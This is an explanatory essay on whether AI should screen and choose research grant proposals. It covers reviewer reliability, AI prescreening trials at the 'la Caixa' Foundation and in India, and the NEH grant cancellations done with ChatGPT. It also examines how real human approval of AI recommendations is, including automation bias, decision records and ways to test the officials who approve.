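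Panels try to resolve such differences through discussion. In the NIH experiment, discussion brought reviewers closer to the rest of their panel but no closer to other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), reports the results on a measure of agreement where 0.8 or more counts as reliable. Individual reviewers scored 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

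An AI system could avoid much of this variation by giving the same proposal the same score every time. But consistency is not enough to show that a system chooses well, since a program that ranked proposals alphabetically would also be consistent.

### Whether scores predict results

The case for grant lotteries assumes that reviewers agree more about weak proposals than about strong ones, and there is evidence that they do. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for top-scoring ones.

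Scores also predict results least well near the funding line, where they matter most. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that nearly all of this association came from the top 2 per cent of scores. Among grants in the top fifth, a randomly chosen grant that later did well had a better score than a randomly chosen one that did not about 54 per cent of the time. The NIH usually draws its funding line between the top 10 and the top 20 per cent.

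Even the success of the top 2 per cent is hard to interpret. Famous scientists may get both better scores and more citations because they are famous. The analysis also covers only funded proposals, so it cannot show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Human reviewers set a low standard for AI, but it may still be difficult to beat. Their low agreement could mean that tired reviewers overlook clues in proposals, in which case a system that has read the whole literature could do much better. It could also mean that nobody can tell from a proposal which of two good projects will succeed, because that depends on things the applicants have yet to discover.

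### A Spanish foundation and an Indian programme

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used AI to screen proposals for biomedical research. It receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds around one in 15 to 20. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation trained three small language models on the texts and review scores of past applications to sort proposals into categories. The system recommends rejecting a proposal only if all three models independently put it in the lowest category. Two experienced evaluators then check the proposal, and it goes to full review if either has a reasonable doubt.

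In 2022 the foundation ran the system in secret alongside its normal process. The models unanimously flagged 116 of 546 proposals. The evaluators reinstated 30 of those they checked, so 86 would have been rejected. One of the 86 won a grant through the normal process. If the foundation made about 30 awards that year, discarding 86 proposals at random would have lost four or five winners, so the screening did better than chance. It would also have spared reviewers about 16 per cent of the applications.

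The winning project that the machine misjudged looked very different from those that usually succeed in the programme. Some human reviewers in the normal process had also doubted it, because they thought its impact would be too local. The two evaluators who checked the machine's recommendation agreed with it.

The foundation first used the system in a live selection round in 2023. It flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and evaluators put 35 of them back into the competition. Only one of the 35 reached the interview stage, and it did not win a grant. Nobody knows how the other 63 would have done, because this time the foundation did not run its normal process in parallel. These figures come from the foundation's staff and suppliers, who concluded that it should keep using the system.

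A test in India had worse results. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) examined 959 proposals to a national programme, of which a committee had sent 323 on to expert review. They asked a large language model whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme's themes, and compared it with a much simpler program that searched for keywords.

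The language model missed 175 of the committee's 323 choices, or 54 per cent, while the keyword program missed 68, or 21 per cent. The model let through slightly fewer unwanted proposals, 96 compared with 115. Its overall accuracy was 72 per cent, but a program that rejected every proposal would have been 66 per cent accurate.

This is a warning about one arrangement, not about AI in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues do not name the model, and their prompt and extra exclusion rules made it less likely to let proposals through. People had written the keyword lists specifically for the programme's priorities. The task was also to identify relevant proposals, not to judge their quality. A funder that gave a current model the full proposals and told it to keep anything doubtful might get a very different result. But since even an impressive model can evidently do worse than a keyword list,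 the funder would have to test this on its own applications.

### What a missed proposal costs

The harm done by a screening error depends on what the funder does with the time that screening saves. Suppose a funder has 3,000 applications, 300 of them strong, and enough money for 300 grants. Without screening, each application gets three reviews, and the panel funds 150 of the strong ones.

Now an AI system screens the applications first. It removes 60 per cent of the 2,700 weaker ones, but also 10 per cent of the 300 strong ones, or 30 proposals. That leaves 1,080 weaker applications and 270 strong ones, so the same 9,000 reviews now cover 1,350 applications, or nearly seven reviews each. If one review has a reliability of 0.23, which is within the Norwegian range, the reliability of an application's average score rises from 0.47 to 0.67. If the panel can therefore pick out 60 per cent of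 the strong proposals it sees, it funds 162 of them, 12 more than before.

The table varies only the share of strong proposals that the screen misses. The last two rows use the error rates from the Indian test.

| Share of strong proposals missed | Strong proposals lost at screening | Strong proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 150 |
| 5% | 15 | 171 |
| 10% | 30 | 162 |
| 21% (keyword program) | 63 | 142 |
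| 54% (language model) | 162 | 83 |

In this example, screening helps if it misses fewer than about one in six strong proposals. If the funder kept the savings and still gave each application three reviews, the panel would find only half of the remaining 270 strong proposals, or 135, so screening would do harm even at an error rate of 10 per cent.

The funder would have trouble discovering its error rate. If that rate is 10 per cent, only 30 of the 1,650 rejected applications are strong, fewer than one in fifty. An official who reread 50 of them would most likely find one strong proposal or none, and might reasonably conclude that the system was working. To estimate the rate properly, she would have to reread several hundred, relying on the same human judgment that the system was supposed to improve on.

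### Recognising a good hypothesis

Screening proposals is different from choosing which idea to pursue. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tested AI models on 1,323 published papers from twelve fields. For each paper, they gave the models the background, the research question, the real hypothesis and fifteen incorrect ones. A random guess would find the real hypothesis 6 per cent of the time.

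They asked GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to name the five most plausible hypotheses in order. It put the real one first 17 per cent of the time. They also tested seven smaller models whose inner workings are open to researchers: two versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Gemma 4, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and GPT OSS 20B. They did not ask these models for an opinion. Instead they calculated how predictable each model found the wording of a hypothesis, given the background and the question:

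surprise = average of −log(probability of each word)

The hypothesis with the lowest surprise counted as the model's choice. This method found the real hypothesis about 33 per cent of the time, as did a variant that uses the model's raw output before converting it into probabilities. The smallest model reached 53 per cent with the variant. However, Rajwal and colleagues picked this out as the best of 14 combinations of model and method after seeing the results, so the figure probably overstates how well that combination would do again.

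The test used only one way of prompting GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so newer models may do considerably better. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read more fluently than the false ones. More fundamentally, the test counted whatever the scientists had published as correct. A perfect score would therefore show that a model can recognise what scientists chose to do, but not that it can identify what they should have done.

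In one reported test that came closer to predicting a result, researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's Co-Scientist how genes move between bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had found. The match is impressive, but one success chosen for publication does not show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

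### Predicting science and steering it

Donal Khosrowi, a philosopher at Leibniz University Hannover, questions whether such tests measure the right thing. Khosrowi's 2026 preprint, *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, discusses systems that forecast discoveries or recommend research. Pursuitworthiness is how far a question or hypothesis deserves further work, which is different from how likely it is to be true. "Aspirin relieves headaches" is almost certainly true but hardly worth another study, while an unlikely hypothesis about how to cure dementia may be well worth pursuing.

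Developers usually test these systems on past research. For example, they train a system on papers published up to 2018 and check whether it can predict which ideas scientists combined in 2021. Success shows that the system has learned something about how science develops, because its predictions could not have influenced work that was already done. Predictions can influence the work once scientists start following the system's advice. If fifty laboratories study a catalyst because the system recommended it, they will publish papers about it, and the system will look accurate even if the catalyst was not worth studying.

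Khosrowi distinguishes five possible effects of a recommendation. It could speed up good work that scientists would have done anyway, lead them to good work they would have missed, draw them into work that is not worth doing, divert them from good work they would otherwise have done, or save them from a bad project. An accuracy score does not separate these effects, because nobody sees what the same scientists would have done without the advice.

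A second problem is that the systems learn to predict which research scientists will do, whether or not it is worth doing. Two ideas may be likely to be combined because the combination is promising, or because the directors of two well-funded institutes are friends. A system trained to forecast papers should use both facts, but only the first is a reason to do the research. Khosrowi warns against inferring "scientists should do this" from "scientists will probably do this." Aiming for surprising predictions does not solve the problem, since people may have neglected an idea because it is bad.

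In another study, 110 research leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,400 AI-generated ideas. Nearly a quarter of the ideas received one of the top two marks for interest, and the researchers then trained systems to predict such ratings. The ratings are closer to a judgment of whether an idea is worth pursuing, but they measure what senior scientists find interesting before anyone has done the work.

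Khosrowi also doubts that systems trained on existing research will suggest truly new ways of thinking, though he treats this as an open question. His last concern is about values. Goals often change during research, which complicates having people set the goals and AI find the best way to reach them. For example, computer scientists began to worry about biased algorithms only after they had built some.

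He concludes that there is not yet a compelling reason to increase or reduce the use of such systems. Much of his argument applies to human panels too. When a panel funds a topic, papers on that topic appear, and nobody sees what the money would have produced elsewhere. So his argument shows that a good record of predicting science would not establish that AI chooses better than people, but it does not show that AI chooses worse.

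### Good projects, poor portfolio

Even a system that judged every project correctly could choose a poor set. Suppose a funder can afford five projects and wants at least one to produce a treatment for a disease. Five candidates depend on the theory that a certain protein causes the disease. The theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 60 per cent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each therefore has a 30 per cent chance overall. Five other candidates rest on five unrelated theories, and each of these projects has a 25 per cent chance of success.

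A system that ranks projects one at a time will choose the five protein projects, since 30 is more than 25. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 49 per cent

For the five unrelated projects it is:

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76 per cent

Although the ranking is right about every project, following it makes a treatment much less likely. A funder that cared only about the average number of successes would still prefer the protein projects, which average 1.5 successes against 1.25, so the best portfolio depends on the funder's goal.

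DeBardeleben suggests that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of a programme. In the example, that might mean funding a direct test of the protein theory before any work that depends on it. He also suggests using several AI models that start from different assumptions, but warns that models with similar training data may all make the same error.

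Human panels also make this mistake. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares a study of AI news services in a language with few speakers with a similar study in English. The English project already has data, accepted measures and preliminary results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. If panels reason this way every year, the smaller language remains poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, even though each decision is defensible and nobody chose that result. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants to help worthwhile questions become competitive.

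AI could correct this if a funder told it to assess whole portfolios. There are more than 75 million ways to choose five projects from a hundred, far more than a committee can compare.

Khosrowi cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Hao and colleagues as a reason for concern that AI may be making research more uniform. The article examines the relation between AI use and the range of topics scientists study. A correlation between the two cannot show that AI is the cause, because scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already prefer popular subjects with plenty of data. The article also concerns scientists who use AI in their own work, whereas a funder using AI to select research could instruct the system to favour variety.

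### Learning to imitate a panel

Each of these tests took its standard of a good choice from people. The "la Caixa" models learned from reviewers' scores, and the Indian study counted a proposal as good if the committee had picked it. *SAGE* (2026), a tool that uses AI to draft grant reviews, takes expert ratings as its reference points. Using human judgment as the standard is reasonable for a tool meant to save reviewers time, but it cannot show that AI is better than reviewers, because any disagreement with them counts as the machine's error.

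Reviewers' unreliability makes the comparison even harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that disagreement among reviewers limits how closely any other method can match them. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, even a system that perfectly predicted the average score of a thousand reviewers could reach a correlation of only 0.5 with one reviewer's scores. A system with a correlation of 0.4 might therefore predict expert opinion nearly as well as possible and still be wrong wherever the experts share a mistake.

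A model can pick up a panel's habits even without the applicants' names. The foundation's staff told their evaluators that the models had no criteria of their own and only looked for similarities with earlier proposals, so the models might flag a project for being unusually original. The evaluators worried that the models could also learn biases from a small group of reviewers who returned every year. The foundation had checked its past decisions for systematic bias and found none, but such a check covers only the biases someone thinks to look for.

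Retraining can reinforce the system's mistakes. The foundation plans to update its models every year, but as the system screens out more proposals, fewer weak ones will receive review scores that the models can learn from. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues therefore expect to use previously discarded proposals as examples of poor ones. If the system wrongly rejects an unusual project this year, and the evaluators agree, next year's system may learn to reject similar ones. The foundation relies on human experts to keep such mistakes out of the data.

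Measuring the results of research instead would avoid imitation, but studies that are never done have no results to measure. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) cites the psychiatrist Simon Wessely's argument that a rejected proposal is often such a study.

A successful career does not prove that a panel chose well. Trattner and LaRosa describe a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose scores fell just above or just below the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. Better research made possible by the first grant did not seem to explain the gap. A model trained to predict who will attract funding would rate the winners as better choices, even though the main difference between the two groups was the first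 grant.

### A trial that could settle it

To find out whether AI chooses better, a funder would have to pay for some projects that only the AI system chose and some that only the panel chose, and compare the results. Projects that both chose can't be used to tell which one chooses better.

Before the trial, the funder would need to define what counts as success and how much weight to give each kind. The panel and the system would then choose separately from the same applications. The funder would draw lots to select projects from those only the panel chose and those only the system chose, and would add a few that neither chose, to find out what both had missed. Years later, assessors would judge the results without knowing who had chosen each project.

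The trial would have to be large. If 20 per cent of the panel's projects succeeded and 30 per cent of the system's did, the funder would need about 290 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the system's rate were only 25 per cent, the funder would need nearly 1,100 in each, so several funders would probably have to take part. But the research would not be an extra expense, since the funders would have spent the money on grants anyway.

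To detect a poor portfolio, or see what happens once applicants learn to write for the AI, funders would have to compare whole programmes rather than single projects. They would assign programmes at random, with AI choosing all the projects in some and panels choosing all the projects in others, and compare the range of questions each programme covered as well as its successes. There might never be enough similar programmes for a precise answer.

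The most awkward problem is that the AI system in the trial will be long out of date before most medical research shows its value. Researchers could ask a newer model to judge the original proposals, but its training data may include the results. The best place to start is therefore research that gives answers within weeks, such as computer experiments or tests of new materials. A laboratory could repeat such a trial several times a year with the latest model and include random samples of the proposals the model rejected.

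If AI clearly outperformed people in those fields, that would be a good reason to let it choose among materials. It would be weaker evidence for letting AI choose among ten-year medical programmes, and would not give a machine the authority to decide which diseases matter most. For now, the evidence supports using AI to remove clearly weak proposals, provided the funder measures how many strong ones the AI removes and uses the time saved to review the rest more carefully.

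## Whether a person's approval amounts to a person's judgment

Most plans for using AI to choose research depend on a person approving the system's recommendations. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, two evaluators check each rejection, and DeBardeleben wants an authorised person to approve every consequential action. These safeguards work only if the people checking or approving a decision judge it themselves. An official who signs without the time, information or power to judge the decision gives only *nominal approval*, and nobody can tell this from the signature alone.

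### What the rules ask of a person

Under 2018 guidance from European data protection regulators, an organisation cannot get around Article 22, the European rule against fully automated decisions, by having an employee click "approve" on everything. The employee's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scored borrowers, and banks then decided on the loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a funder's AI ranking could count as the decision when officers almost always follow it.

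It is less clear that the law covers grants. Article 22 protects individuals, while many grants go to universities, and a refusal may not affect anyone seriously enough for the article to apply. A biologist who loses her salary along with her grant would have a better case than an astronomer who loses a night of telescope time. The article also exempts decisions that a law authorises, that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

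The European Commission also gives researchers non-binding advice. Its first guidelines on generative AI, from 2024, asked researchers not to rely substantially on generative AI when evaluating other people's proposals. A third edition, *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, followed in May 2026. According to the Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, the revision kept the same approach and reinforced recommendations about accountability, transparency and responsibility.

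Some funders have banned AI from parts of the review process. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health told reviewers not to use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. That December the US National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. In September 2024 UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, barred its assessors from using generative AI.

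These rules protect applicants' confidential ideas, and the stricter ones stop a reviewer from presenting a chatbot's opinion as her own. But reviewers only advise, so banning them from using chatbots does not make the officials who decide judge carefully. At the National Institutes of Health, the director of each institute makes the final choice. At the NSF, a programme officer recommends projects and a division director usually approves them.

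In an August 2025 executive order, Donald Trump told the political appointees who oversee federal grants to use their own judgment and not to defer routinely to anyone's recommendations, including those of peer reviewers. But an appointee can obey this order by overruling experts without understanding their advice.

### The White House plan of July 2026

The White House also wants some research funded without a panel's agreement. On 21 July 2026, its Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a plan for federal research. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists among the aims supporting individual scientists over "legacy institutions" and funding research by means other than "slow consensus peer review." An accompanying memorandum directs agencies to carry out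 the recommendations in fiscal year 2028. McKenzie (2026) reports in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* that the plan describes the present system as centred on elite institutions and failing researchers with bold ideas.

One proposed alternative is a "golden ticket", which would let an agency's technical reviewers recommend unconventional proposals that a panel might reject, according to the American Institute of Physics. The NSF is piloting the idea in its technology directorate. Because one person has to want a project enough to use the ticket on it, critics can easily find out whose judgment put the project forward and question that person about it.

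AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* lists AI for science as one of the plan's four themes. The golden ticket is for human reviewers, but it could also help a funder that screens applications with AI, since an officer could use one to rescue a proposal the software had rejected. She would have to find that proposal first, though, and if the software had rejected 1,650 applications and she had time to read forty, she would probably never open the one that deserved her ticket.

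### Fourteen hundred cancelled grants

In April 2025 the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after using ChatGPT to help sort them. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research and public education in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Scholars' associations and individual grantees sued. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), the 143-page ruling by a federal judge in New York, gives an unusually detailed account of who decided what.

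Expert panels normally review the NEH's grant proposals, the staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair, and the chair decides. Chairs accept the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about twenty years, could remember it cancelling only a couple of grants. In the examples he recalled, the recipient had broken the terms.

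In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

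Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that the NEH's own staff had considered unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

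ChatGPT's answers were often strange. It answered yes for a history of how plastics companies had persuaded cities to change their building codes. It also answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to display a full-size skeleton, because the museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience.

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the resulting lists without knowing that ChatGPT had helped produce them. On 31 March Fox told him of pressure from the top. Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no such pressure from the White House, and that he and Fox had claimed it to make McDonald hurry. On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that projects should continue if the explanation beside them showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

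The cancellation letters ended with McDonald's name as an electronic signature. DOGE staff had drafted them, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature and presumed that somebody at DOGE had.

The letter that McMahon reproduces told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It also said that the grant failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had checked whether each recipient had complied. It did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the recipient's project, so a historian of the plastics industry could not have learned from it why she had lost her grant.

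McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful because DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end, because cancelling grants for the views they seemed to express violated the First Amendment, and because the choices violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected that argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

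The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that the scholars' associations welcomed the ruling. The agency has begun restoring the grants, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. An appeals court is still considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the Supreme Court declined in November to hear a separate case over two agencies' attempts to cancel research grants at the University of California.

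### What ChatGPT contributed

ChatGPT may not have changed the outcome for many of the 1,400 cancelled grants. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, less than 3%. Some of the cancelled grants had no DEI mark. McMahon counts ChatGPT's answers among the means DOGE used to select grants, along with keywords and the date of the award. But because nearly all the grants were cancelled, there was little for ChatGPT to sort, and its main contribution was probably a written reason to put next to each grant.

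Fox and Cavanaugh therefore did not quite delegate the decision to ChatGPT. They wanted to cancel grants, and they chose a question likely to produce a yes. They asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI, so even a slight connection would count.

None of the people involved fully owned the decision. McDonald testified that he had the final say, but he could not explain why the list spared a project to add Revolutionary-era entries to an encyclopedia of Virginia and cancelled others that also mentioned inclusiveness. He had asked for exceptions and not got them. McMahon concluded that McDonald's name on the letters was "simply a fig leaf".

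He also had only fifteen working days, from DOGE's first meeting with him to the date on the letters. If he had spent all eight hours of each day reading about the 1,477 grants, he would have had just under five minutes per grant.

Fox and Cavanaugh had the power in practice but no legal right to use it. They were defendants only in their official capacities, and McMahon awarded no damages, so the ruling required neither of them to pay anything. They could give reasons. For example, when asked about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, Fox said that it was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalized female voices. But the government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Fox gave his reason a year later, to opposing lawyers, so it is poor evidence that he weighed it at the time.

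### Missing the machine's mistakes

McDonald noticed that some of the explanations made no sense. Many people who check a machine's recommendations would have missed this, even with enough time and the power to reject them. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice *automation bias*.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments on a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

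Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans of the kind they read every day at work, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80 per cent of the time when the supplied rating was correct, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent.

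A programme officer who reviews an AI system's rejections may be in a worse position than these radiologists. A biopsy sometimes shows a radiologist that she was wrong, and she can then adjust how much she trusts the system. An officer rarely learns whether a rejection was wrong, so she may keep trusting a poor system for years. However, she usually has days to decide and can ask a colleague. These experiments give good reason to suspect that her approval adds less than it appears to, but they do not show how much less.

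Governments still rely on such approval. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the people who operate it.

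Before using an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could review and reject the plan. Under this proposal, a research funder would have to test its officers as well as its software. If the officers caught only a fifth of the software's mistakes in a trial, the funder could not still cite their approval as a safeguard.

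Training would help with automation bias, but it would not have helped McDonald, who saw the mistakes and had no power to correct them. Even perfectly trained staff may report to someone who ignores what they find.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can serve a purpose similar to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, reacted wrongly. Public discussion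 concentrated on their errors and paid less attention to the cockpit automation, which had left them little to do until they had to take over.

McDonald fits part of this description. The letters gave his email address for urgent questions, so an angry grantee would have written to someone who had tried to prevent some of the cancellations and did not know how DOGE had chosen them. But unlike a helpless operator, he had legal authority over NEH grants as acting chairman, and he let DOGE use his name. Refusing might not have saved any grants, but it would have made it harder to pretend that the agency had made the decision.

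A more typical crumple zone would be a junior programme officer who has to approve 3,000 AI rejections in a month. If a newspaper later discovers that the system had marked down every proposal in tropical medicine, the funder can truthfully say that she approved each rejection. This is a serious danger in demanding a named owner, because naming a person is easy, while giving her time and power costs money and slows things down. An institution under pressure may do only the first, which would leave her worse off than if she had not been named, without helping the applicants.

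The government's argument about ChatGPT tried to move blame in the other direction, from people to a machine. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering. Someone responsible for a kind of decision makes a process or another person appear responsible for it. When the result is open to criticism, they use that appearance to hide their own part and avoid accounting for it. Using an algorithm is therefore not laundering if the user hides nothing, as when a funder adopts an AI ranking, says so, and explains and defends its choice.

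DOGE's conduct seems to meet this definition twice. Its staff chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, but the government's lawyers attributed the classification to ChatGPT. The staff also put McDonald's name on the letters, so that a decision by two people without legal authority looked like the decision of the official who had it. Neither attempt worked in court, but the letters had already misled the grantees about who made the decision, and most people who lose a grant never have a judge review the decision.

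### Decision records

The court could work out who decided only because it obtained the documents. At first the government produced 27 and said the record was complete. Those documents contained no explanation of how the grants had been selected and no mention of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. She ruled thirteen months after the cancellations, by which time many of the funded projects should have been finished.

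A *decision record* would make such an investigation much quicker. Whoever approves an allocation would write down, at the time, what the AI system recommended, what she read, what she concluded and why, and which alternatives she rejected. If the NEH had kept one, a grantee could have asked to see a single page.

But DOGE did keep a similar record. Its spreadsheets had a "DEI Rationale" column with a short reason beside each grant. At a glance, it looked as if somebody had considered each project individually. An AI system can now write fluent, specific reasons for 3,000 refusals in a few minutes, so a full record is weak evidence that a person judged anything. It would be better evidence if the officer had to write down her own view before seeing the recommendation, and if the software stored the time of each entry. A reader could then see whether she had disagreed with the system in some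 cases, or had approved 200 refusals in a few hours.

### Responsibility maps

A *responsibility map* would set out who does what before a system goes into use. For an AI ranking, it would name the people who set the criteria, test the system, answer applicants, and have the power to overrule the system or switch it off. Assigning these roles in advance prevents people from claiming after a scandal that the matter was someone else's job. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King, who built the robot Adam, makes a related call for accountability and complete provenance, meaning a full record of where each result came from.

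Congress had already written a map of this kind into law for the NEH. The chair decides on applications after hearing from the council, and the law lists what the chair may do if a grantee fails to fulfil a grant's purposes. McMahon could use the map in court to compare what the law required with what had happened, but it did not stop Fox and Cavanaugh in April 2025. A funder's internal map would be weaker still, since the managers who might want to ignore it could also rewrite it. Publishing it would help, because an applicant could then object that the wrong person had refused her.

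### What scientists want to check

Researchers who use AI agents in their own work face a smaller version of the same problem, since they have to stand behind results they did not produce. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. The scientists cared about more than correct answers, and Ai2 sorted their concerns into five kinds: validation, privacy, objectivity, transparency and accountability. Accountability covered who has to verify a finding that AI helped to produce, and who stands behind it.

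Several of them checked AI summaries against the original papers. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers and tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Checking the answer was not enough, because a researcher may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method she asked for and which files it opened. An official who approves an AI ranking needs much the same information, because the reason for funding a project may look sound until she learns that the system missed three studies that contradict it.

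One early-career biologist was deliberately limiting their use of AI so as to learn skills they could pass on to future students. Officials who approve AI rankings could lose the same kind of skill.

The views of seventeen people from a network Ai2 already knew cannot be generalized to all scientists, and these people discussed doing research, not funding it. Ai2 suggests turning their concerns into tests, such as whether an agent overlooks contrary evidence or opens files it has no permission to use. Ai2 says it still has to develop these proposals and try them out with scientists.

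### Testing the person who approves

The most demanding remedy requires a named person who states her reasons and has real power to refuse. Outsiders can see her name and read her reasons. It is harder for them to tell whether she could have refused, but the best sign is that she sometimes does and that her refusal stands. The evaluators at the "la Caixa" Foundation reinstated about a third of the proposals that the models flagged in 2023, so they were free to disagree. McDonald also disagreed, but DOGE overruled him.

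A low rate of disagreement is harder to interpret. NEH chairs followed their council more than 90 per cent of the time, and nobody concluded that they approved its advice without thinking, because several layers of experts had already reviewed each proposal. An officer who confirms 99 per cent of an AI system's rejections may be careless, or the system may be very good.

A funder could test whether an officer's approval reflects her own judgment by planting mistakes among the AI system's rejections. It could take ten old proposals that led to excellent research, remove the names, and mix them in with the real rejections. An officer who normally catches half of such mistakes would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times, so if she misses them all, her approval is almost certainly worth little. Nobody would lose a grant, since the planted proposals are not in the competition. Airports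 already test security staff this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary luggage. A funder would have difficulty finding old proposals that the officer does not recognise, particularly if the research became famous.

Some experimental evidence also supports having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of showing people an AI system's suggestions for healthier meals. Designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the suggestion, reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did. They did not eliminate it, and people liked them less. Choosing a substitute ingredient is very different from choosing between research programmes, so a funder would have to repeat the experiment with its own staff.

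Support for decision records and responsibility maps comes more from argument and cases like the NEH's than from trials. An outsider can confirm that a funder has published them, but not that they have made anyone judge more carefully. A funder could test this by randomly dividing its officers into two groups, asking officers in only one group to write down their views before seeing the AI's ranking, and counting how many of the planted proposals each group rescued. Publishing the counts with the year's awards would give applicants a rough idea of how much an officer's approval was worth.
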